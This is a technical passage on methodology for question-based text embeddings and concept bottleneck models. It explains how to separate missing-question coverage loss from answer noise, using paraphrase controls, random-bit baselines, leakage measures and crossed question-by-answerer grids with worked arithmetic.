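Synthetic data don't need human labels. Skirzyński and colleagues created 7,680 fictional robots from nine binary body features, and a known rule determines each robot's type. The robots can appear as images, as written descriptions at three levels of complexity, or as a table of their true features. A reader that uses the table gets perfect answers, so its score is the value that extrapolating from the written descriptions should give.

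Researchers can simulate missing questions in the same way. *scCBGM* (2026) generates artificial data on cells with known properties, then, in separate tests, removes some properties, flips others, or adds duplicates and irrelevant ones. For text, a researcher could make a table of 2,000 imaginary complaints with 100 attributes each, have one LLM write the complaints, and have another answer questions about them. Leaving 20 attributes off the question list would create a coverage loss of known size, and the researcher could check whether the method misclassifies any of that loss as noise.

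Synthetic complaints are likely to be easier than real ones. An LLM told to mention a late delivery will usually do so plainly, whereas a customer may write "happy birthday to my son, three weeks ago". The LLM may also leave out an attribute or add one that isn't in the table, so it is worth having a person compare some complaints with their entries. An extrapolation that fails on these texts is unlikely to work on real complaints, but one that succeeds still needs the check against human answers.

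## Checking that added questions add content

A question-count curve can still be rising at the end of the pool for reasons other than missing questions. The new questions may repeat old ones and average out errors in the answers, or they may be more general or more specific than the old ones. If small classifiers answer the questions from an opaque embedding, the answers may also carry information from that embedding that is unrelated to the questions.

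### Paraphrases as repeated answers

Benara and colleagues asked GPT-4 for non-overlapping questions in five of their six prompts, and they describe elastic net as a way to remove redundant questions. But the 29 questions that elastic net selected still include the pair noted earlier, which ask whether a sentence mentions or references a specific location or place. Fourteen of the 29 cover only six subjects: three are about dialogue, three about sensations, and two each about places, time, planning and philosophical thoughts.

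Benara and colleagues measure a question's importance by its average absolute weight, relative to the top question. The "mention" question scores 0.547 and the "reference" question 0.545. The elastic net's ridge penalty spreads weight evenly over near-copies, which is probably why both questions were kept.

If the LLM always answered both questions correctly, their columns would be identical and the second would add nothing. Suppose instead that each answer has a reliability of 0.5 and the errors are independent. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the two has a reliability of 0.67, so the regression can use 67% of the information about places instead of 50%. The question-count curve rises even though the list covers nothing new. A better answerer could have produced the same improvement, so this gain counts as part of the noise loss.

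### Counting questions by their answers

The *effective number of questions* is the number of uncorrelated questions that would span as much variation as the actual list. One way to estimate it starts from a table of the correlations between every pair of questions. The table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₘ for *m* questions, measure how much the answers vary along *m* perpendicular directions, each a weighted mixture of questions. Their participation ratio is

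(λ₁ + … + λₘ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₘ²)

For *m* uncorrelated questions, every eigenvalue is 1 and the ratio is *m*. For *m* copies of one question, the first eigenvalue is *m*, the others are zero, and the ratio is 1.

There is no need to calculate the eigenvalues. They always add up to *m*, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the table, including the 1s on the diagonal. The ratio is therefore

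m / (1 + (m − 1) × r²)

where r² is the average squared correlation between different questions. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, it is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.0025), or about 286.

| Number of questions | Effective number, correlation 0.05 | Effective number, correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 286 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 385 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 100 |

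Even weak correlations greatly reduce the content that new questions add to a long list. At a correlation of 0.05, going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 adds only about 99 effective questions.

Random errors in the answers make a list of questions look more varied than it is, because they weaken the correlations between questions. If the true correlation between questions is 0.10 and every answer has a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.05. For a list of 1,000 questions, the effective number then appears to be 286 instead of 91. To correct this, a researcher can divide each correlation by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities.

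Using too few texts has the opposite effect, because uncorrelated questions still show small correlations by chance. The average square of these correlations is 1/(n − 1) for *n* texts. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 texts, chance correlations alone would reduce the effective number to about 500. Subtracting 1/(n − 1) from the measured r² before correcting for reliability removes most of this bias.

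More than 286 of the 1,000 questions can be useful even when the effective number is 286. When every correlation is 0.05, one eigenvalue is about 51 and the other 999 are each 0.95. The large eigenvalue might reflect only the model's tendency to answer yes more often for longer texts, and without it the ratio would be 999. The effective number is therefore better for comparing lists answered for the same texts than for deciding how many questions to keep.

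### Why filtering by wording can miss duplicates

Sun et al. and Oda et al. filter their questions before building the full table of answers. They convert the wording of each question into an opaque embedding and treat two questions as duplicates if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.9 for short descriptions of images. This and its other filters cut the average number of descriptions per class from 26.4 to 17.5.

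Questions with different wording can have nearly the same answers. The retailer might ask "Did the parcel arrive late?" and "Did the customer wait longer than promised?" Both may well pass the filter, even though they get the same answer for almost every complaint. Oda and colleagues' deepest level includes one question about whether the information is "related to health or medical conditions" and another about whether it is in "a clinical or educational context". In their example, the model answers yes to both questions for two texts about blood pressure.

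The filter can also remove a question it should keep. "Has the customer asked for a refund?" and "Has the customer received a refund?" have similar wording, but the difference is important to the retailer, so dropping either question would reduce coverage.

Comparing the answers themselves is safer. The researcher answers every candidate question for the same sample of texts, then examines pairs whose answers have a strong positive or negative correlation. Negative correlations matter because "Is the review positive?" and "Is the review negative?" contain much the same information. The sample has to be large enough to include rare properties, since a question answered yes for 1% of texts gets only about ten yeses from 1,000. It also has to resemble the texts on which the embedding will be used. In a collection of football reports, a question about a goalkeeper and a question about a match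 would separate match reports from transfer reports, even though the two may seem to duplicate each other.

### Subtracting a paraphrase curve

A more direct test is to add only paraphrases and see how much the score rises. The researcher starts with 100 questions, adds one rewording of each to make a list of 200, then adds two more of each to make 400. The same model answers every version, and the researcher refits the reader for each list. For a second curve, the researcher starts with the same 100 questions and adds new ones instead.

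With invented but plausible scores, the results might be:

| Questions on the list | New questions added | Only paraphrases added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 3.1 |

Adding new questions raises the score by 6.0 points, while adding paraphrases of the old questions raises it by 2.9. The 3.1-point difference probably underestimates what the new content adds. New questions overlap less with the old ones than paraphrases do, so they should average out fewer errors, and subtracting the full paraphrase gain removes too much.

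The rewordings must keep the meaning. If "Does the complaint mention a delay?" becomes "Is the customer angry about a delay?", the paraphrase adds content and the subtraction understates the real gain. Having people answer a few questions and their rewordings for the same texts is a useful check. Their answers should match, apart from occasional mistakes.

If the score is a plain cosine similarity, every question needs the same number of rewordings. When each question has three versions with identical answers, the number of shared yeses and each text's yes-count both triple, so the cosine stays the same. If only the question about delays had three versions, it would count three times as much as any other question, and the score could change even if every answer were correct.

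Neither Sun and colleagues nor Oda and colleagues report a paraphrase curve, so we don't know how much of the rise in their scores came from averaging out errors.

### More questions of a worse kind

Sun and colleagues compared two lists of questions, using the same type of classifier to answer both. The first was CQG-MBQA's list, written by contrasting clusters of texts. They generated the second, which they call QAEmb-MBQA, by adapting one of QA-Emb's prompts, which shows the LLM some example texts and asks for questions about them.

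| | QAEmb-MBQA | CQG-MBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 10,654 | 9,614 |
| Threshold for duplicates | 0.925 | 0.8 |
| Agreement with GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 96% |
| Similarity | 65.20 | 77.60 |
| Clustering | 29.02 | 35.48 |
| Retrieval | 17.03 | 30.30 |

QAEmb-MBQA scores 12.40 points lower on similarity than CQG-MBQA, even though it has about 1,000 more questions. Replacing its questions with CQG-MBQA's shrinks the gap to AnglE from 20.73 points to 8.33.

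The answers are unlikely to explain much of this difference. By the calculation used earlier for CQG-MBQA, the correlation between the classifiers' answers and GPT-4o-mini's is about 0.78 for QAEmb-MBQA and 0.82 for CQG-MBQA. Averaged over thousands of questions, such a small difference probably lowers the score by far less than 12 points.

The two lists also differ in other ways. The looser threshold lets more near-duplicates into QAEmb-MBQA, so its effective number of questions may well be smaller. The prompt also included example questions that Benara and colleagues had designed for first-person stories in the brain study, while Sun and colleagues needed questions for texts of every kind. Better examples might have produced a better list. The comparison shows that this list was worse, but it's weaker evidence against writing questions from examples in general.

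QAEmb-MBQA's questions also get yes answers too easily, and a question that gets a yes for nearly every text does little to tell texts apart. On average, two sentences in the similarity datasets share 1,467 yeses (14% of the questions), compared with 449 (5%) for CQG-MBQA.

### Comparing general and specific questions at the same count

Oda and colleagues' questions become both more numerous and more specific at deeper levels. To separate these two changes, the researchers ran the comparison of equal-length lists mentioned earlier. They drew random questions from the deeper levels to match the number at a shallower one, and averaged the scores over five random seeds. General and specific questions scored about the same at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.7, general questions tended to do better, and their advantage was greatest when the lists were short.

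The share of yes answers explains why list length matters. Suppose specific questions get a yes for 1% of texts and general ones for 10%. With 200 questions, a text gets an average of two yeses from the specific list and 20 from the general one. If the answers are independent, about 13% of texts get no yeses from the specific list, so their cosine with any other text is undefined. With 3,462 questions, a text gets about 35 yeses even from the specific list, so the cosine is based on much more information. Lowering the threshold also helps because it turns some noes into yeses.

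The result at 0.3 suggests that similarity rises from level to level mainly because the number of questions increases. This partly supports using the levels as a stand-in for a question-count curve, as in the earlier extrapolation. But the extrapolation used scores at a threshold of 0.5, where general questions may have had a small advantage. Any such advantage would have raised the scores of the shorter lists and made the curve look flatter than a true question-count curve.

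Lists drawn at random from one pool avoid this problem because they have, on average, the same mixture of general and specific questions. Someone who extends a list by asking an LLM for finer distinctions should run a test like Oda and colleagues' before attributing any improvement to the larger number of questions. Recording the average share of yes answers at each list size also helps, because if that share changes as the list grows, the kind of question has probably changed too.

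### When answers carry more than the question asks

*Leakage* is information in an answer that doesn't come from the property its question asks about. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term "task leakage" for cases where

I(predicted answer; outcome) > I(true answer; outcome)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A predicted answer that leaks is more informative about the outcome than the correct answer would be.

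CQG-MBQA is open to leakage because its classifiers take only a text's AnglE vector as input. In Oda and colleagues' version, which has the same structure, each classifier reduces the vector's 1,024 entries to eight numbers and then to a single probability. It learns the 8,209 weights this requires from only 100 texts, which are too few to fully determine the boundary between yes and no answers. Its answer for a new text may therefore depend partly on how AnglE arranges texts and on the random initial weights.

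Leakage also distorts the split between coverage loss and noise loss. Correct answers contain no leakage, so leakage raises the observed score but not the perfect-answer score. Suppose CQG-MBQA's questions would score only 74 with correct answers, and leakage helps raise the observed score to 77.60. The noise loss is then 74 − 77.60 = −3.60 points and the coverage loss is 85.93 − 74 = 11.93 points. The observed gap of 8.33 points would be much smaller than the coverage loss, and better answers would lower the score.

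*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an early example of leakage in image classification. It studied concept bottleneck models whose readers use scores instead of yes/no answers. In one test, the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the two concepts were whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. The scores for these concepts contained more information about the digits than correct yes/no answers would have. In another test, which used random concepts, leakage grew with the number of concepts. A question-count curve for those concepts could therefore rise through leakage alone.

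*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains the cause geometrically. Each concept score depends on the input's position along a direction set by the classifier's weights, so several scores together preserve some of the structure of the original data, whatever the concepts mean.

### A control made of random bits

Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of this information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such rounding an ad hoc way to restrict what passes through the concepts. But a long list of yes/no answers can still leak a lot of information, and a control built from random bits shows how much.

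Charikar (2002) introduced the method in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* to compare large numbers of objects using short codes. He took the idea of a random dividing plane from Goemans and Williamson, who had used it to approximately solve a problem about splitting networks. As in the earlier example with AnglE, each bit records whether a text's vector points towards a random direction (1) or away from it (0). The researcher draws each coordinate of the direction from a normal distribution.

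The earlier formula gives a chance of θ/π that the bits of two vectors at an angle θ differ. This is because the boundary between 0 and 1 crosses the plane containing both vectors in a line through the origin, and every orientation of that line is equally likely. The bits differ only if the line passes between the two vectors, which happens for a fraction θ/π of the orientations.

The share of differing bits therefore estimates the angle. If 3,333 of 10,000 bits differ, the angle is about 60 degrees and the cosine is about 0.5. The standard error of the share is at most 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, which corresponds to 0.9 degrees.

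Random bits also produce a convincing question-count curve. Suppose that the angles between pairs of sentences have a standard deviation of 15 degrees, so the expected share of differing bits has a standard deviation of 15/180 = 0.083. If *e* is the standard error from using a limited number of bits, the correlation between the estimated and true angles is about

0.083 / √(0.083² + e²)

Multiplying this by AnglE's similarity score of 85.93 gives a rough prediction for the random bits.

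| Number of random bits | Standard error, *e* | Predicted similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 86 |

The curve climbs by about 12 points and levels off, much as a curve for real questions might, even though none of the bits has any meaning. So when the classifiers read an opaque embedding, a rising curve is weak evidence that the questions matter.

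For a fair control, the random bits should have the same share of yeses as the real answers. If the real answers are yes 12% of the time, the researcher can move the cutoff for each random direction so that only 12% of texts get a 1. The formula θ/π no longer applies, but the bits can still be compared with the same cosine as before. The researcher then plots both curves together. At any count where the questions score higher than the random bits, their meaning is probably helping. Otherwise, the score doesn't show that the questions add anything.

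### Random words in place of questions

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar control for image classification in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They used CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space, to describe each image by its cosine similarity to hundreds of phrases. They then trained a linear classifier on those similarities. In one version, GPT-3 wrote the phrases to describe useful visual features. In another, each phrase was one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary.

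On the bird dataset CUB, 512 random phrases did as well as 512 phrases from GPT-3. With 256 random phrases, accuracy was nearly as good, but with 64 it fell sharply. Yan and colleagues suggest that the vectors for random phrases are almost perpendicular to one another. If there are as many perpendicular directions as entries in the image vector, the similarities preserve all the information in that vector, whatever the phrases mean.

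They also tried phrases that differed only in colour, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". When there were many phrases, these did worse than random words because they point in similar directions and lose information. With only a few phrases, they did better, presumably because wing colour helps to identify birds. Meaning therefore mattered most for short lists, so a high score from a short list is more convincing evidence of content than one from a long list. Yan and colleagues' own method, which searched for the most useful phrases, reached 60.27% accuracy on the 200 species with only 32 phrases and 65.17% with 312.

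Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring 312 attributes designed by people. CLIP's similarity scores gave 52.60% accuracy, while yes/no labels from human annotators gave 47.38%. They conclude that the human labels are noisier. Leakage could also explain the gap, since a similarity score for "red wings" may also reflect the bird's shape or the background. The difference in format could contribute too, because a graded score can hold more information than a yes or no.

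*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) found that adding random words or characters to class names worked as well as adding descriptions written by GPT. This control has since become more common. For example, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses random phrases as a baseline for its concepts.

Some published lists accidentally include nearly random phrases. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) looked at the concepts that three systems use to identify birds from photographs. Even after filtering, the concepts included "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice". No photograph can show how a bird sounds, but a model can still score every image for "loud, rasping voice", and a classifier can use that score.

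One of those three systems, *VLG-CBM* (2024), also proposes a way to control leakage. Because even random concepts can perform well when there are enough of them, it compares models at the same "number of effective concepts", which limits how many concepts the final classifier can use. Despite the similar name, this differs from the participation ratio, which measures how much the answers overlap.

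### Measuring leakage directly

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that probabilities provide about an outcome beyond what yes/no answers provide:

H(outcome | yes/no answers) − H(outcome | yes/no answers and probabilities)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In practice, a researcher can fit the reader to the yes/no answers, fit it again with the probabilities added, and compare the two on held-out texts. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, since a probability of 0.5 can mean a text is partly about health. This measure also can't detect leakage through the yes/no answers. CQG-MBQA's vector contains only yes/no answers, so its measured leakage would be zero by definition.

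A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model predicts the label from its concepts either. Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much more information each predicted concept carries about the label than its true value does. The result was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for the variant ProbCBM and 0.002 for another variant, ECBM. ECBM's score is close to zero because the model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

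The most informative test for question-based embeddings is to have an LLM read the texts and answer the same questions. That would be too expensive for millions of articles, but a similarity dataset is far smaller. At the price per answer implied by Sun and colleagues' estimate, GPT-4o-mini could answer all 9,614 questions about each of 3,000 sentences for about $80.

The researcher would then compute the similarity score once with the classifiers' answers and once with GPT-4o-mini's. If the classifiers score higher, leakage is a likely cause, although they may also have smoothed out some of GPT-4o-mini's random errors. Having GPT-4o-mini answer several rewordings of each question and taking the majority vote would reduce those errors. If the classifiers still score higher, leakage becomes more likely. If GPT-4o-mini scores higher, the classifiers' mistakes lowered their score more than any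 leakage raised it.

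## Crossing the two axes and reading the result

A question-count curve keeps the answerer fixed, and an answer-quality curve keeps the questions fixed, so neither shows what happens when both improve. Suppose the court from the earlier example tries a stronger model and gains one point, then goes back to the old model, adds questions about procedure and gains two. Both curves look nearly flat, and the court could reasonably give up. Using the new questions and the stronger model together might still raise the score by seven points, because the old model may be bad at questions such as "Did the appeal fail because of a missed deadline?" and the stronger model may be good at them.

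The retailer could have the opposite problem. If its new questions mostly reword old ones, they average out errors that a stronger model wouldn't make.

| | Court judgments | Customer complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, weaker model | 77 | 77 |
| Long list, weaker model | 79 | 81 |
| Short list, stronger model | 78 | 82 |
| Long list, stronger model | 84 | 83 |

The retailer's two curves show gains of four and five points, which add up to more than its eight-point gap, but making both changes together gains only six points.

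Changing both the questions and the quality of the answers, without also scoring the two versions that change only one, doesn't separate their effects either. When Oda and colleagues rebuilt CQG-MBQA, they used a longer list of questions but trained the classifiers on a tenth as many texts, so the answers were probably worse. Compared with the original, the retrieval score rose by 7.82 points on ArguAna and fell by 7.64 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. These two versions alone don't show how much of either change came from the questions.

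### Dividing a joint gain

Call the four scores in the table *a* (short list, weaker model), *b* (long list, weaker model), *c* (short list, stronger model) and *d* (long list, stronger model). The *interaction* is the amount by which the joint gain differs from the sum of the two separate gains:

interaction = (d − a) − (b − a) − (c − a) = d − b − c + a

It is 84 − 79 − 78 + 77 = 4 points for the court and −3 for the retailer.

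When the interaction isn't zero, each change is worth a different amount depending on which comes first. If the court adds its questions first, they gain two points and the stronger model then gains five. If it changes the model first, the model gains one point and the questions then gain six. The *order-averaged share* is the mean over the two orders:

questions' share = ½ × [(b − a) + (d − c)]

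answers' share = ½ × [(c − a) + (d − b)]

The court's shares are 4 for questions and 3 for answers, and the retailer's are 2.5 and 3.5. Game theorists call these Shapley values and use them to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the partners. The shares always add up to the total gain, because each is the gain from making one change alone plus half of the interaction.

Splitting the interaction in half is a convention. If the court can't afford a stronger model, the useful figure is the two points that new questions would gain with its current model. Coverage loss and noise loss are defined by correcting the answers first and keeping the existing questions, so a positive interaction counts toward the coverage loss. If the court's stronger model never made a mistake, the noise loss would be one point and the coverage loss seven, but new questions would recover only two of those seven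 points without the better answers.

Subtracting one share from the other gives a simple result:

questions' share − answers' share = b − c

Lengthening the list has a larger share than strengthening the model exactly when the long list with the weaker model scores higher than the short list with the stronger one. Rescaling the scores, for example by squaring correlations, changes the sizes of the shares and the interaction, but it doesn't change which of *b* and *c* is higher, as long as it preserves the order of the scores.

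### The grid in the QA-Emb paper

Nobody appears to have published a full crossed experiment on question-based text embeddings, with random lists of several sizes and answerers of measured quality. The closest substitute is a table in the appendix of the QA-Emb paper, where Benara and colleagues scored three lists of questions with four answerers for each of the three listeners, all with 8 delays. These are the average brain-prediction scores:

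| Questions | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-3 8B with worked examples | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 376 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.111 |
| 518 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| 674 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.116 |

The comparison uses Mistral as the weaker answerer and the ensemble as the stronger one, each with 376 and 674 questions. The longer list adds 0.001 with Mistral and 0.005 with the ensemble, so the questions' share is the average, 0.003. The ensemble adds 0.007 with the short list and 0.011 with the long one, so the answers' share is 0.009. The interaction is 0.004. Better answers account for three-quarters of the total gain of 0.012, which suggests that noise is the bigger problem.

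With LLaMA as the weaker answerer, the result changes. The longer list adds 0.005 with either answerer, and the ensemble adds 0.004 with either list. There is no interaction, and the questions now have the slightly larger share. Applying the same arithmetic to each listener gives:

| Weaker answerer | Listener | Questions' share | Answers' share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0065 | 0.003 |
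| Mistral | 2 | 0.0000 | 0.0120 | 0.008 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.003 |
| LLaMA | 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.000 |
| LLaMA | 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0065 | −0.003 |
| LLaMA | 3 | 0.0070 | 0.0030 | 0.004 |

These shares are new calculations from the published scores, and Benara and colleagues do not draw these conclusions. For the third listener, questions and answers matter equally when Mistral is the weaker answerer. With LLaMA, the interaction averages zero, but it is negative for the second listener and positive for the third.

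With LLaMA, questions lead by *b* − *c*, or 0.112 − 0.111 = 0.001, which rounding alone could account for. Each score could be off by up to 0.0005, so the true lead could be anywhere from zero to 0.002. With Mistral, answers lead by 0.006, which is too large for rounding to explain.

With only three listeners, though, neither lead is reliable. For Mistral, *b* − *c* is −0.005, −0.012 and 0.000 for the three listeners, and the 95% interval for the mean is about −0.021 to 0.009. For LLaMA, the interval is about −0.006 to 0.008. The interaction with Mistral is positive for all three listeners, but its interval also includes zero.

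The interaction is also doubtful because all of it comes from the last 156 questions, which lower Mistral's score by 0.003 and raise the ensemble's by 0.001. Lengthening the list to 518 questions (the middle row of the grid) adds 0.004 with both Mistral and the ensemble. Going from 518 questions to 674 lowered the score in 5 of the 12 combinations of listener and answerer. The extra questions may have been poor, or the regression may have struggled to learn the extra weights.

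The three lists also differ in the kinds of questions they contain, not just the number, because they aren't random draws from one pool. The first 376 questions came from general prompts about meaning and first-person stories. The next 142 came from a prompt about the neuroscience literature and another that showed sentences from the stories to GPT-4. The last 156 came from a request for more diverse questions.

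The answer axis has a similar problem, because averaging gives the ensemble a finer scale as well as fewer errors. LLaMA with worked examples still gives plain yes/no answers. With 376 questions it scores 0.001 higher than ordinary LLaMA, and with 674 it scores 0.002 higher. Both answerers are small (7 and 8 billion parameters) and date from 2024 or earlier. A modern model could make far fewer mistakes, which might increase the answers' share or show that there was little left to gain.

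### Why the two changes help or replace each other

New questions that cover new properties should produce a positive interaction. Suppose each question measures a different, unrelated property that explains 0.1% of the variance in some outcome. An answer with a reliability of 0.5 captures half of that, so 100 questions explain 5% and 200 explain 10%. With a reliability of 0.8, they explain 8% and 16%. Adding the second 100 questions therefore gains 8 percentage points instead of 5, because each new answer carries more information.

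Repeated questions have the opposite effect. By the Spearman-Brown formula, when each answer has a reliability of 0.5, one version of a question captures 50% of the information about a property and three versions capture 75%. At a reliability of 0.8, one version captures 80% and three capture 92%.

| | Unrelated questions (100, then 200) | Versions of one question (1, then 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, reliability 0.5 | 5% | 50% |
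| Long list, reliability 0.5 | 10% | 75% |
| Short list, reliability 0.8 | 8% | 80% |
| Long list, reliability 0.8 | 16% | 92% |
| Interaction | 3 points | −13 points |

The sign of the interaction therefore suggests whether a longer list adds content or mostly averages out errors, but it is not conclusive, because most lists do some of both and the effects can cancel. The interaction also depends on the choice of scale. For the unrelated questions, doubling the list doubles the explained variance at either reliability, so the interaction is zero on a logarithmic scale. Scores near a ceiling also tend to produce negative interactions, because they leave little room for a second improvement. The paraphrase control described earlier is a more direct test.

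The interaction can be larger if the new questions are also harder. Answering whether a judgment concerns an employment dispute takes less skill than answering whether the claimant exhausted an internal appeal. A weak model might answer the first with a reliability of 0.7 and the second with 0.2, so the second question would add very little until the model improves.

Specific questions may not always be harder, however. The classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained reproduced GPT-4o-mini's answers slightly better for questions about particular clusters than for the more generic QAEmb-MBQA questions. Specific questions often have an obvious answer, because most texts have nothing to do with them.

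The equal-count comparison by Oda and colleagues comes closest to a published interaction of this kind, because specific questions tended to fall behind broad ones only at a high threshold. They used the same type of classifier throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a more accurate one.

Overlap is common even in lists without obvious paraphrases. Oda and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For many pairs of levels, the model judged that more than 67% of the specific questions implied their matched broader question. For example, a text that discusses low blood pressure is about health. A list with both levels contains many questions that bear on health, so wrongly answering no to the broad one does less damage. Researchers can also use such pairs to check an answerer without human labels, by counting how often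 it answers yes to the specific question and no to the broad one it implies.

### Putting both changes on one scale

Even precise shares would depend on the size of each step. Going from 376 questions to 674 is less than a doubling, and there's no way to say whether that is a bigger change than going from Mistral to the ensemble. If Benara and colleagues had started with 100 questions, the questions' share would probably have been larger, even though the final list and its answers would be the same.

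One solution is to divide each gain by the number of extra answers it requires per passage. In QA-Emb, going from 376 questions to 674 requires 298 more answers. The ensemble needs at least three answers to every question, so using it with the 376-question list requires at least 752 more.

| Starting point (376 questions) | Gain per 100 extra answers from more questions | Gain per 100 extra answers from the ensemble |
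|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
| LLaMA | 0.0017 | 0.0005 |

Replacing Mistral with LLaMA needs no extra answers and adds 0.003 with the short question list and 0.007 with the long one. For someone using Mistral, the ensemble seems a better use of money than more questions, while the reverse seems true for someone using LLaMA. LLaMA with 674 questions also scores slightly higher than the ensemble with 376 and needs about 40% fewer answers. These differences are as uncertain as the shares, but they are a reason to try a different model of the same size before paying for several.

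The cost of a larger model changes the comparison much more. At the prices Sun and colleagues used, the budget for GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 questions about a text would cover only about 336 answers from GPT-4o. GPT-4o would be worth its price only if those 336 answers were more useful than the cheaper model's 10,000. That seems unlikely for a general-purpose embedding, since the similarity score for CQG-MBQA kept rising until about 3,000 questions. It could well be true for a court that needs 300 difficult questions answered about a few thousand judgments.

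For diagnosis, the share of the gap that each change closes is often more useful than its cost. In the published QA-Emb comparison, the opaque embedding scores about 0.125, so the gap is about 0.021 with Mistral and 376 questions. More questions close 14% of it, better answers close 43%, and 43% remains. Starting from LLaMA, the figures are 28%, 22% and 50%. These percentages make tasks with different scores easier to compare, but they depend on the steps chosen along each axis. Extending both axes as far as possible, to a fitted plateau for questions and an estimated score with perfect answers, reduces this dependence, but both extrapolations have large errors.

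### Reading the slopes

Before using the grid to make a decision, the researcher needs to define a steep slope. A reasonable rule uses the largest improvement the budget allows on each axis. The slope is steep if that improvement closes at least a tenth of the gap and the 95% interval for the share closed excludes zero. It is flat if the whole interval lies below a tenth. Otherwise, the result is undecided and the researcher needs more texts. The one-tenth cutoff is arbitrary, and a researcher with a small budget might prefer a higher one.

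| More questions | Better answers | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Flat | The list is missing content | Write questions on new subjects, after checking the gain against random bits if classifiers supply the answers |
| Flat | Steep | The answers are noisy | Use a stronger model or clearer wording, then measure the question slope again |
| Steep | Steep | Both, or overlapping questions that average out errors | Look at the interaction and run the paraphrase control |
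| Flat | Flat | The answer format, the reader, the source of questions, or content that questions don't reach | Try both changes together, then change the format and the reader |

A steep question slope is stronger evidence of missing questions when the answer slope is flat. If adding questions helped only by averaging out answer errors, a model that made fewer errors should have raised the score too. This argument fails if the stronger model makes the same mistakes as the weaker one, so it requires evidence that the answers improved.

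When both slopes are steep and the interaction is negative, the two changes are partly substitutes. The retailer should make the cheaper change and measure again before paying for the other, because a stronger model would reduce the gain from its extra questions from four points to one. When the interaction is positive, as for the court, making only one change could waste most of the money spent on it.

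A flat question slope is the least conclusive result in the table. It applies only to the source that wrote the questions. A stronger answerer can also make the slope steep again, so the researcher should measure it with the best available answerer as well as the current one.

### When both slopes are flat

The first score to check is the one with both improvements. The court's separate curves were nearly flat, but the two changes together raised the score by seven points. If the score barely rises even with both improvements, the cause of the gap lies outside the two axes.

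The answer format is a likely cause of low scores with short question lists. Wang and colleagues attribute the length of question lists, often 9,000 or 10,000 questions, to the restriction to 0 and 1. Their own scores, reported earlier, form a grid of length and format, although the entries are similarities to example texts instead of answers. Going from 200 entries to 500 adds 4.53 points with yes/no values but only 0.83 with graded ones. The order-averaged shares are 2.68 points for length and 8.80 for format, with an interaction of −3.70. Much of the gain from extra entries therefore came from making up for coarse values. A researcher who suspects the same of a question list can add format as a third axis, which increases the grid from four scores to eight and the number of possible orders from two to six.

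The reader can also hide an improvement, and so can the way researchers prepare the data it predicts. The reviewer in *Open reviews* asked whether the 100 summary patterns used to fit the 35-question model capture 90% or only 40% of the variation in the original recordings, and worried that the compression favours simpler models. If it discards the activity that specific questions would predict, no question list or answerer can recover it. The reviewer also questioned averaging a listener's responses over 5 or 10 playings of a test story, because people don't follow a story the same way once they know how it ends. Averaging strengthens responses that stay the same and weakens any that depend on surprise. Refitting with the original voxels would test for the first problem, and scoring on the first playing alone would test for the second.

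Some content may be hard to capture with the usual kind of question. On NFCorpus, a medical search collection, Oda and colleagues' score rose only from 5.47 with 861 questions to 8.36 with 13,914, while AnglE scored 38.65. Sun and colleagues tested a simple alternative on the same collection, an embedding with one entry for each word or piece of a word in BERT's vocabulary. It scored 21.51, compared with 9.74 for CQG-MBQA. On SciFact, it scored 47.36, compared with 32.80 for CQG-MBQA.

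Each entry in that simple representation amounts to a yes/no question, such as "Does the text contain the word 'statin'?", which a computer answers without error. So questions can capture at least some of the content, but GPT-4o-mini doesn't write questions like these when prompted for insightful properties shared by a group of articles. A flat question slope on a search task may therefore mean that the list needs questions about names and technical terms. Adding a few thousand word questions would test this and takes little compute. The simple representation scored only 56.22 on sentence similarity, so it can't replace the other questions.

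Researchers disagree about why the 35-question model did poorly on ECoG, which records from electrodes placed directly on the brain and tracks activity much more closely in time than fMRI. According to *Open reviews*, Singh and colleagues expected more accurate answers to questions about sound to improve the result substantially. A reviewer doubted this because LLaMA and GPT embeddings predicted the same recordings better than acoustic features did. If embeddings made from text alone do well, sound probably isn't the main thing the questions lack. Crossing text and sound questions with weaker and stronger answerers would help settle the disagreement.

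### A minimum grid and what it costs

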